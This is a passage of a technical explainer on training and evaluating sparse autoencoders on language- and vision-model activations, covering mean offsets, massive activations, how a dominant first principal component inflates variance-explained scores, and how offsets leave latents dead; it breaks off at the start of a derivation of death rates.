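# Handling outlier dimensions and activation offsets when training sparse autoencoders

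## Sparse autoencoders and the uneven geometry of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations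 overlap, and SAEs are meant to separate them.

That job is easiest when the activations are spread fairly evenly around zero, which is rarely true in real models. Their mean is often away from zero, a few coordinates are much larger than the others, and a handful of tokens can have vectors hundreds of times longer than the rest.

### The residual stream

Most of the SAEs discussed here read from the residual stream of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers. Each layer then does two things. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the token's vector; each adds its output to it. The residual stream is this running sum, an idea that Elhage, Nanda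 and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, helped to establish. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feed-forward output),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. Because everything is additive, a huge number that an early block writes stays in the vector until a later block writes its negative.

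Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory none should have special significance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Encoder, decoder and bias

For an activation vector x, a typical SAE computes

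z = f(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each entry of z is a latent. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, and the latent's raw score (its pre-activation) is the dot product of that row with x − b, plus the latent's entry in the encoder bias c. The function f sets most scores to zero. A latent fires when its value after f is nonzero, and that value multiplies the latent's column of the decoder matrix D, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these scaled directions and the decoder bias b. Training adjusts E, c, D and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average.

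A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has several times as many latents as its input has coordinates, and sometimes far more. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

The decoder bias b is subtracted from the encoder's input and added back to the decoder's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that this amounts to subtracting one fixed vector from all activations. If b equals the average activation, the encoder receives only each token's difference from the average. But b must either learn that value in training or be set to it. Some implementations use b only at the output.

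### How the main designs enforce sparsity

Without a restriction on z, an SAE could use all its latents at once and explain nothing. The natural quantity to restrict is L0, the number of latents that fire on a token. But L0 is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly.

The oldest common design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latent activations, to the loss. The penalty pushes small activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be large. Suppose a latent with a unit-length decoder direction should have activation a. If its actual activation is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the activation always comes out too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction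 would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so L1 recipes usually hold the decoder directions at unit length.

TopK keeps the k largest scores for each token and zeroes the rest, so it can drop the penalty and train on squared error alone. Gao and colleagues adopted it partly to avoid shrinkage and partly because it lets the experimenter choose L0 directly. In practice, they add a small auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which never fire.

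A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens then use a single latent and others more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place before a text, is at the low end of this range. When the trained SAE is in use, a fixed threshold estimated from earlier batches replaces the selection across a batch and determines which latents fire.

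JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. Because the function jumps at the threshold, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains it with straight-through estimators, which supply a substitute gradient where the true one is useless. These estimators also make it possible to penalise L0 directly, but reaching a particular L0 requires a search over penalty strengths.

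The L1 penalty grows with the size of a latent's activation, while TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU restrict only which latents fire. These three therefore penalize an enormous activation no more than a tiny one. This matters in the residual stream, where some activations are enormous.

### Offsets, outlier dimensions and massive activations

The mean offset, μ, is the average activation vector at a given layer. Every token shares it, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the offset's severity with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. In GPT-2, γ is below 1. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, γ is about 15, so the mean is about fifteen times as long as the typical deviation from it.

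An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates. If it has nearly the same large value on every token, it adds to the mean offset. Simon and her co-authors found this pattern in the layers where most latents die. An outlier dimension can also vary widely from token to token, which adds to the variance.

A massive activation is an extreme value at one coordinate of one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and loosely defined it as a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same hidden state. Among about 40,000 activations for a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four that qualified. The largest was around 2,000, against a median of 0.2. The four were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or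 line break. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". In Google's Gemma 3 they exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

Some authors use "outlier dimension" for the coordinates that hold massive activations, and others reserve it for coordinates that are large on many tokens. The two definitions can refer to different coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied an older test for outlier features, which requires magnitudes above 6 across a sizeable share of layers and tokens. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

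### Where massive activations come from, and what they do

Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they are absent after the first layer and fully formed after the second. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them across layers in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early feed-forward blocks write the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks largely cancel them by writing roughly equal values of opposite sign. SAEs are usually trained on middle layers, where these activations are at full size.

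The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention block reduces to one fixed linear map that is the same for every prompt. This map moves the token's vector toward a particular trigger direction. The feed-forward block's response to this direction grows roughly with the square of the input, so a moderate alignment produces a very large output. The token's position matters far more than its meaning. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

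The details of the amplifier are still in dispute. The 2026 account assumes that the gate inside the feed-forward block passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found that this approximately holds in only one. They trace the trigger to a single input coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example, while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved to coordinate 894, it produced massive activations. Moving that value to other coordinates did not. This is good evidence about the trigger in that model. Both accounts include the quadratic growth.

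The leading explanation for the function of massive activations involves attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they mean. An attention head's weights must sum to 1 across the tokens it can attend to, even when none of them is useful. A sink absorbs that weight harmlessly. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) counts a head as sinking when the BOS token receives at least 0.3 of its attention on average. In most middle layers of LLaMA3 8B, 85–100% of heads met that test. Deleting what the first feed-forward block writes to the BOS token removed the massive activation and reduced the share of sinking heads to zero.

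So in a trained model the sinks depend on the massive activations, but a model trained differently can have sinks without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the normalization, the step that rescales a token's vector before each block. Ordinary normalization divides the vector by its length, which turns the token with massive activations into nearly the same sparse vector on every prompt and makes it easy for attention to target. With an extra normalization after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. The standard design seems to produce massive activations as a by-product, which the trained model then relies on.

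LLaMA2-7B relies heavily on its massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set only these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, went to infinity. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity on WikiText unchanged at 5.47. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Any SAE whose output goes back into the model has to reconstruct them accurately.

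### A worked example

Five invented tokens with four coordinates each are enough to show how the measurements interact.

| Token | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first) | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Coordinate 1 is an offset with the same value on every token. Token A has a very large value in coordinate 2, which represents a massive activation. Tokens B, C, D and E differ from one another only in coordinates 3 and 4.

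Averaging each column gives μ = (10, 20, 0, 0), with length √500 ≈ 22.4. The variances (the average squared distances from the mean) are 0, 1,600, 0.8 and 0.8. They add up to 1,601.6, so ‖σ‖ = √1,601.6 ≈ 40.0 and γ = 22.4/40.0 ≈ 0.56.

PC1, the first principal component, is the direction along which the centered activations vary most, and w1 is the fraction of the total variance along it. PC1 is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Here the coordinates do not covary, so PC1 is coordinate 2, and because of one token out of five, w1 = 1,600/1,601.6 ≈ 99.9%.

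Subtracting the mean does not help. Token A becomes (0, 80, 0, 0), and the others become (0, −20, ±1, ±1). This removes the offset in coordinate 1, but w1 is still 99.9% because variance is already measured from the mean. Worse, the four ordinary tokens now have a −20 in coordinate 2, because token A raised the mean there to 20. In general, if one token in N has the value M in some coordinate and the others have zero, the average square of that coordinate is M²/N before centering and (M²/N)(1 − 1/N) after, so with a thousand tokens, centering reduces it by a thousandth.

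Without token A, μ is (10, 0, 0, 0), γ rises to 10/√2 ≈ 7.1, and w1 drops to 50%, the lowest value possible with two directions left. The massive activation had inflated ‖σ‖, which kept γ low despite a severe offset. Simon and colleagues guard against a version of this problem by normalizing each token before computing γ.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for uncentered activations. Let M be the squared length of the huge token, R the summed squared lengths of all the others, and α (between 0 and 1) a measure of how closely the others line up with it. Then the top direction accounts for at least M + αR of the total squared length, M + R. In the example, M is 10,100, R is 408 and α is about 0.01, so the top direction holds at least 96% of the total. The theorem does not directly cover centered data, but by the rule above, centering changes little when the huge tokens are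 rare.

Real models have thousands of coordinates and far rarer massive tokens, but a rough calculation for LLaMA2-7B suggests that the effect survives. A value of 2,557 at one token in 4,096 adds about 1,600 to the variance. If the model's 4,096 coordinates otherwise have standard deviations near 0.5, they add about 1,000 in total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence from direct measurement. Delisle and Tan computed PC1 on centered activations from the middle layers of ten language models and found w1 between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). Leaving out the first position cut w1 from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but w1 stayed at 99.7% in Qwen, so the first position alone cannot explain the high value there.

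### Why squared error favours the largest directions

Squared error adds up over perpendicular directions, so the total is the squared error along PC1 plus the squared error along everything else. If an SAE outputs only the mean along a direction, its average squared error along that direction equals the direction's variance. In the example, an SAE that always outputs the mean has an average squared error of 1,601.6. Reconstructing coordinate 2 perfectly would reduce this by 1,600, while reconstructing coordinates 3 and 4 perfectly would reduce it by only 1.6.

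Even small errors along PC1 outweigh everything else in the loss. If the SAE gets each token's position along coordinate 2 wrong by 5%, it adds 0.05² × 1,600 = 4 to the squared error, more than twice as much as discarding coordinates 3 and 4 altogether. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error itself, so early in training nearly all of the gradient to the encoder and decoder comes from PC1. The remaining directions have little influence on training until PC1 is reconstructed almost exactly. The loss doesn't account for the fact that PC1 may reflect a near-constant value at a few tokens while the differences between ordinary words lie in other directions. The standard score for an SAE, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), divides this same squared error by the total variance, so it weights the directions in the same way.

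## How one direction can hide reconstruction error

### Fraction of variance unexplained

FVU divides by the variance because activations differ greatly in scale: a squared error of 500 could be excellent for one model and useless for another. As a formula:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

E is the average over tokens. The denominator is the error of an SAE that outputs the mean offset μ for every token, so that SAE scores 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and anything worse than the constant output scores above 1. Many papers, including *Aligned Training* (2026), report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. Gao and colleagues report FVU itself as a normalized squared error.

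In the five-token example above, suppose an SAE reconstructs coordinates 1 and 2 perfectly and always outputs zero for coordinates 3 and 4. Its error is 1.6 and the variance is 1,601.6, so its FVU is 0.001 and it explains 99.9% of the variance. Yet the four ordinary tokens, B, C, D and E, all get the same reconstruction, (10, 0, 0, 0), so every difference between them is lost.

### Splitting the score along PC1

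One direction also hides reconstruction error in real models, and we can derive how much. The total squared error is the sum of the squared error along PC1 and the squared error in all other directions, and the total variance splits the same way.

Call the total variance V. PC1 holds w1·V of it, and all the other directions together hold (1 − w1)·V. Let FVU_PC1 be the average squared error along PC1 divided by w1·V, and let FVU_content be the average squared error in the other directions divided by (1 − w1)·V. Adding the two errors and dividing by V gives

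FVU_total = w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero, and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

Delisle and Tan, who introduced content FVU, call the right-hand side the dominance factor. Trained SAEs usually meet the condition because minimizing squared error favors reconstructing PC1 first. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on nine language models and scored them on held-out text. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

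For GPT-2, PC1 holds 96.85% of the variance (w1), so the dominance factor is 1/0.0315 ≈ 31.7. Multiplying the SAEs' total FVU of 0.0044 by this factor predicts a content FVU of about 0.14, and the measured value is 0.141. On a smaller validation set, total FVU was 0.0043 and content FVU was 0.137. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w1 is 99.888% and the factor is almost 900. Those SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

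| Model | w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Delisle and Tan scored nine sets of SAEs by total FVU and by content FVU. The Qwen SAEs drop from first place by total FVU to last by content FVU, while the SAEs for Pythia-70M, a tiny model, rise from seventh to first. Only the GPT-2 SAEs keep their rank, which is second.

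Comparisons within one layer of one model are much safer. If two SAEs both reconstruct PC1 almost exactly and are scored on the same tokens, their total and content FVUs differ by the same factor, so the SAE with the lower total FVU also has the lower content FVU. Comparisons across models, layers or datasets are unreliable, as is reading "99.96% explained" as an absolute grade.

To put the 33% unexplained in context, Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), also using 64 coefficients outside PC1. Using the 64 components after PC1 for every token left 59% of Qwen's content variance unexplained, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 47%. The SAE left 32% on the same data. For GPT-2, the three figures were 54%, 36% and 14%. So the SAEs have learned a good deal about the content, but far less than the total score suggests.

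Content FVU also has weaknesses. It removes only one direction, which is enough when no second direction dominates. In the middle of Pythia-160M, for example, PC1 holds 92.4% of the variance and the second component holds 0.69%, or about 9% of the remainder. But Simon and colleagues report that in Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 components hold 99% of the variance, so removing one would not be enough. Content FVU also includes the extreme tokens, whose errors need not lie along PC1. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs, tokens with very large norms are only 1.9% of the total, but their average squared error outside PC1 is 18 times that of ordinary tokens, so they account for about a quarter of all content error. In GPT-2 the equivalent share is under 1%.

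### Dividing by the wrong baseline

The mean offset causes a separate distortion when the denominator is E‖x‖², the average squared length of the activations, instead of their variance. The two differ by the squared length of the mean:

E‖x‖² = ‖σ‖² + ‖μ‖² = (1 + γ²)‖σ‖²

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, rearranges the same identity to compute variance as the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean. Without that subtraction, every score is too small by a factor of 1 + γ². For example, predicting μ for every input scores 1/(1 + γ²) instead of 1.

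In the five-token example without token A, the variance is 2 and the average squared length is 102. An SAE that outputs (10, 0, 0, 0) for every token captures none of the differences between them, and its FVU is 1. With the uncentered denominator, which is the average squared length, its score is 2/102 ≈ 0.02, so it looks as if the SAE explains 98% of the variance.

Real offsets can be this large. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, so a constant guess appears to explain 99.6%. Simon and colleagues measured a γ of about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, which gives 98.5%. Both figures apply to activations normalized token by token. In GPT-2, the error is less than a factor of two.

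Using the correct denominator removes this distortion completely but doesn't affect the one from PC1. The two distortions can still have a common cause, since a massive activation affects both the mean and PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between PC1 and the mean, so they point in almost the same direction.

### What happens to released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also rescored other groups' published SAEs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they split into pieces of at most 128 tokens. They followed each group's conventions for normalizing activations and leaving out special tokens. The table gives the ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which would be 1 if PC1 made no difference.

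| Release | Model | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |

Most of the published scores are still reliable, largely because of which tokens were counted. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and masked the start, end and padding tokens when scoring them. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens reduces PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. But at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio is still 1.56. Four SAEs at that layer have total FVUs from 0.146 to 0.249 but the same ratio to three decimal places, which is consistent with the ratio depending on the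 activations and not on the SAE.

Comparing total FVU across releases could also be misleading. A Llama Scope SAE at layer 16 has a total FVU of 0.37, about a thousand times that of Delisle and Tan's own Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, but their content FVUs are similar, at 0.38 for Llama Scope and 0.33 for Qwen.

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs work on activations that Gao and colleagues centered and scaled to unit length, token by token, and the ratio of 1.03 was computed in that space. When Delisle and Tan scored the same SAE in the original activation space, the ratio was 10.9. Scaling to unit length stops tokens with massive activations from counting more than other tokens, as they do in the original space. Both choices are valid, but they measure different things, and converting one score to the other requires the token norms.

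In Qwen-Scope, an SAE at layer 18 with 50 active latents has a total FVU of 0.225 but a content FVU of about 21. If the total variance is 100 units, PC1 holds 99.1 of them and everything else holds 0.9. The SAE's error is 22.5 units, of which about 3.8 lie along PC1 and 18.7 elsewhere. Outside PC1, the SAE therefore does far worse than a constant guess, even though its total error looks moderate. The shortcut formula overestimates the ratio of content FVU to total FVU here, giving 111 instead of 92, because the error along PC1 is no longer negligible.

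Nearly all of this error comes from a small fraction of tokens. The Qwen Team excluded activations with extremely large norms from the SAE's training data (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026), so the SAE never learned to reconstruct them. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.82% of tokens whose norms were more than five times the median, content FVU fell from 21 to 0.34, but total FVU rose from 0.225 to 0.329. The drop in content FVU means the removed tokens must have accounted for at least 98% of the original content error.

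Removing the extreme tokens made total FVU worse even though it removed most of the error. Total FVU is in effect an average over tokens, weighted by each token's squared distance from the mean. The extreme tokens had almost all of the weight, and the SAE's error on them was about 22% of their variance, compared with 33% on ordinary tokens. Removing them took away an even larger share of the variance than of the error, so total FVU rose to 33%. At layer 7, the SAE's error on the extreme tokens was slightly larger than their variance, and removing them improved total FVU from 1.02 to 0.24.

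Even the choice of norm cutoff can greatly change total FVU. At layer 30, the extreme norms lie between 10 and 20 times the median, so a cutoff at 20 times the median removes nothing and gives a total FVU of 0.074, while a cutoff at 10 times gives 0.283. Content FVU changes little, from 0.295 to 0.308.

### One SAE, six scores

An evaluator can change an SAE's total score by changing only the text run through the model. Delisle and Tan did this with one published SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 32 fire on each token.

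| Context length | Tokens scored | w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | All but the first | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | All but the first | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | All but separators | 31.6% | 0.122 | 0.178 |

Total FVU grows fivefold from the first row to the last, while content FVU falls slightly. The main reason is that longer contexts dilute the massive activations, which tend to occur near the start of a sequence. The first position is one token in 128 in the shortest contexts but one in 2,049 in the longest. With fewer extreme tokens, PC1 holds less of the variance and total FVU moves toward content FVU. The first position isn't the only source, since w1 is still 80% without it. At the longest setting, leaving out 22 separator tokens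 among 100,000 changes total FVU from 0.119 to 0.122.

Published evaluations differ at least this much in context length. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues used 1,024. The BOS token at the start of the context also matters. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out cut w1 from 77% to 9% in Gemma-2-2B.

Position also affects reconstruction error when special tokens are excluded. Lieberum and colleagues masked special tokens and plotted error against position in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. The error was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For residual-stream SAEs, it kept rising more slowly before levelling off. Early tokens have little context behind them, so their activations presumably contain less to reconstruct. A test on short texts has a higher proportion of these easy tokens.

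### Registers in a vision model

Changing the model can have the same effect. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Some of its patch tokens develop extremely large norms, much as language models develop massive activations. Earlier research found that these tokens often come from background patches, and that the model reuses them to store intermediate results. A register is an extra token where the model can store those results instead.

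Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on patch activations from layer 8 of DINOv2 in four settings. The first used a model without registers, and the second used a model trained with four registers. In the other two, they added a register after the model had been trained and redirected the output of some neurons to it, two in one setting and 50 in the other.

| Setting | Largest norm / median | w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
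|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 57.2 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Added register, 2 neurons | 18.6 | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Added register, 50 neurons | 2.3 | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Registers from training | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

With registers, total FVU rises more than 30-fold, while content FVU rises by about a quarter. The large patches had supplied a huge amount of variance that was easy to reconstruct, and without them the total score shows the reconstruction error that this variance had hidden. The setting with 50 redirected neurons is the best evidence, because it uses the same model weights as the first row, while the model trained with registers is a different network.

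A high explained variance on another vision model is therefore hard to judge by itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.9978 for an SAE on image patches and uses this as the main measure of quality. The activations were centered, which removes the mean offset, but the content FVU still depends on PC1's share of the variance. With an overall FVU of 0.0022, the content FVU would be about 0.004 if PC1 held half the variance and about 0.06 if it held 96.2%, as in DINOv2. With Qwen-2.5-7B's share, it would be nearly 2, which is worse than a constant guess.

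### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

FVU weights directions by their variance, but the model may weight them quite differently. To test this, researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually use cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, and an increase of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10%.

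Delisle and Tan's interventions on the original activations show that a direction's variance is an unreliable guide to how much the model uses it. Fixing every token's position along PC1 at the average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same along random directions barely changed the loss. So PC1 matters to the model, and an SAE that reconstructs it badly should score badly. In Gemma-2-9B, however, removing the second principal component lowered the loss from 2.76 to 2.67.

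PC1 is important but often very easy to predict. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average for its position in the text, GPT-2's loss was 3.933, compared with 3.929 for the unmodified model, and Llama-3.1-8B's loss did not change. In these two models, most of an SAE's total score comes from reproducing a value that position alone almost determines. But the same replacement left Qwen's loss at 4.44, well above normal.

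Many papers convert the loss into a fraction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the procedure in full. The evaluator runs the model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the activation at the SAE's layer set to zero, and once with the reconstruction in its place. The score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

A score of 1 means the loss matches the untouched model's, and 0 means it matches the loss with the activations zeroed. This measure has a weak baseline, as E‖x‖² did. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that the denominator is very large and almost any SAE scores well. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats, an SAE that raises it by 0.2 nats scores 0.98. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents scored 0.982 on GPT-4, but the loss with the SAE in place was only as good as that of a model trained with 10%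 of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report this compute comparison. Lieberum and colleagues use the plain increase in loss as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one.

Across models, neither total FVU nor content FVU reliably predicts the increase in loss. Of Delisle and Tan's nine sets of SAEs, those for Gemma-2-9B have the worst total FVU but the smallest increase in loss, 0.080 nats. Those for Pythia-70M have the best content FVU but the second-largest increase, 0.176 nats.

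They can also conflict within one model. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that PC1 no longer dominates, and took all their measurements after undoing the rescaling.

| SAE | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2, whitened | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, standard | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
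| Qwen-2.5-7B, whitened | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 2.465 |

In both models, whitening made total FVU worse and content FVU better. The loss got worse in GPT-2, as total FVU did, but improved in Qwen, as content FVU did. A plausible explanation is that content FVU improved enough in Qwen to outweigh the extra error along PC1, but barely improved in GPT-2. Whatever the explanation, content FVU isn't a "true" score that should simply replace total FVU.

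FVU and loss can also disagree for reasons unrelated to PC1. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVUs for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. They suggest this is because everything later in the network reads from the residual stream, while one attention or MLP output is only a small part of it. They also tested SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-9B on activations from its chat version. The loss was almost as good as with SAEs trained on the chat version, but the gap in FVU was larger. They guess that chat training adds features that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, the loss measure misses those features, which would be a problem for anyone studying them.

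FVU and loss agree best when very little else changes. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the total number of latents, loss and squared error were related by a clean power law. At the same squared error, though, TopK SAEs gave a lower loss than SAEs with other activation functions.

### What a comparable score needs

For another researcher to compare a reconstruction score with their own, the report has to state:

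- the formula, including the denominator and the tokens used to compute the mean (a constant guess of μ should score exactly 1 when μ is the mean of the scored tokens);
- whether the error was measured on the original activations or after normalization;
- the dataset, the context length, whether a BOS token was added, and which tokens were left out, with any norm cutoff and the share of tokens it removed;
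- PC1's share of the variance on the same tokens, and content FVU beside total FVU;
- the number of active latents, plus any other numbers passed directly to the output, such as a token's norm or its position along PC1;
- the loss of the untouched model and the increase in nats with the SAE in place, and whether the reconstruction also replaced the activations of special tokens.

If a paper has room for only one number besides the usual total FVU, w1 is the most useful, because readers can then estimate content FVU with a single division. The estimate fails when the SAE reconstructs PC1 poorly, as it does at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B.

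## How a mean offset kills latents, and what centering does

A mean offset distorts scores, but it does more harm during training, when it can leave most of an SAE's latents dead. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while more than 70% died on AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, the share of dead latents fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. If 70% of its latents are dead, an SAE with 32,000 latents can represent at most 9,600 features, and the remaining latents may have to combine features the SAE was supposed to separate.

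In the affected layers, most latents were dead before the first training step, so the large offset did not kill them by corrupting the gradients and slowly derailing training, as first suspected.

### The constant and varying parts of a pre-activation

Call a latent's row of the encoder matrix w. If all biases start at zero, the latent's pre-activation is w·x. Writing x as μ + (x − μ) splits it into two parts:

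w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The shift, w·μ, is the same for every token, while the signal, w·(x − μ), depends on the token. A latent can respond to the text only if the signal is large enough to change whether the latent fires.

Suppose one coordinate of the activations is close to 1,000 on every token, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's encoder vector w has length 1, the part of its pre-activation that varies between tokens also has a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to every pre-activation, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it never fires. The weight has to be within about 0.004 of zero for the latent's firing to depend on the token. With 1,000 coordinates, a typical entry of a random unit vector is about 0.03, so only about one latent in nine starts in that range.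 The rest split evenly between always firing and never firing.

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on its encoder row or its entry in the encoder bias, so that error cannot adjust those parameters to make it fire again. Simon and colleagues call this dead-by-ReLU, because the latent's pre-activation is always negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

TopK can also kill latents, because a latent can have a positive pre-activation on every token and still never be among the k largest. In the example, the shifts of different latents have a standard deviation of about 32. If the SAE has 8,192 latents and keeps 64, a latent needs a pre-activation of roughly 76 to be selected. The latent with a shift of +10 fires constantly in a ReLU SAE but is dead in a TopK SAE. The paper calls this dead-by-TopK.

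### Deriving the death rates

Both death rates depend on the activations only through γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. The derivation assumes that encoder rows start as random unit vectors and that a latent's signal is normally distributed across tokens.

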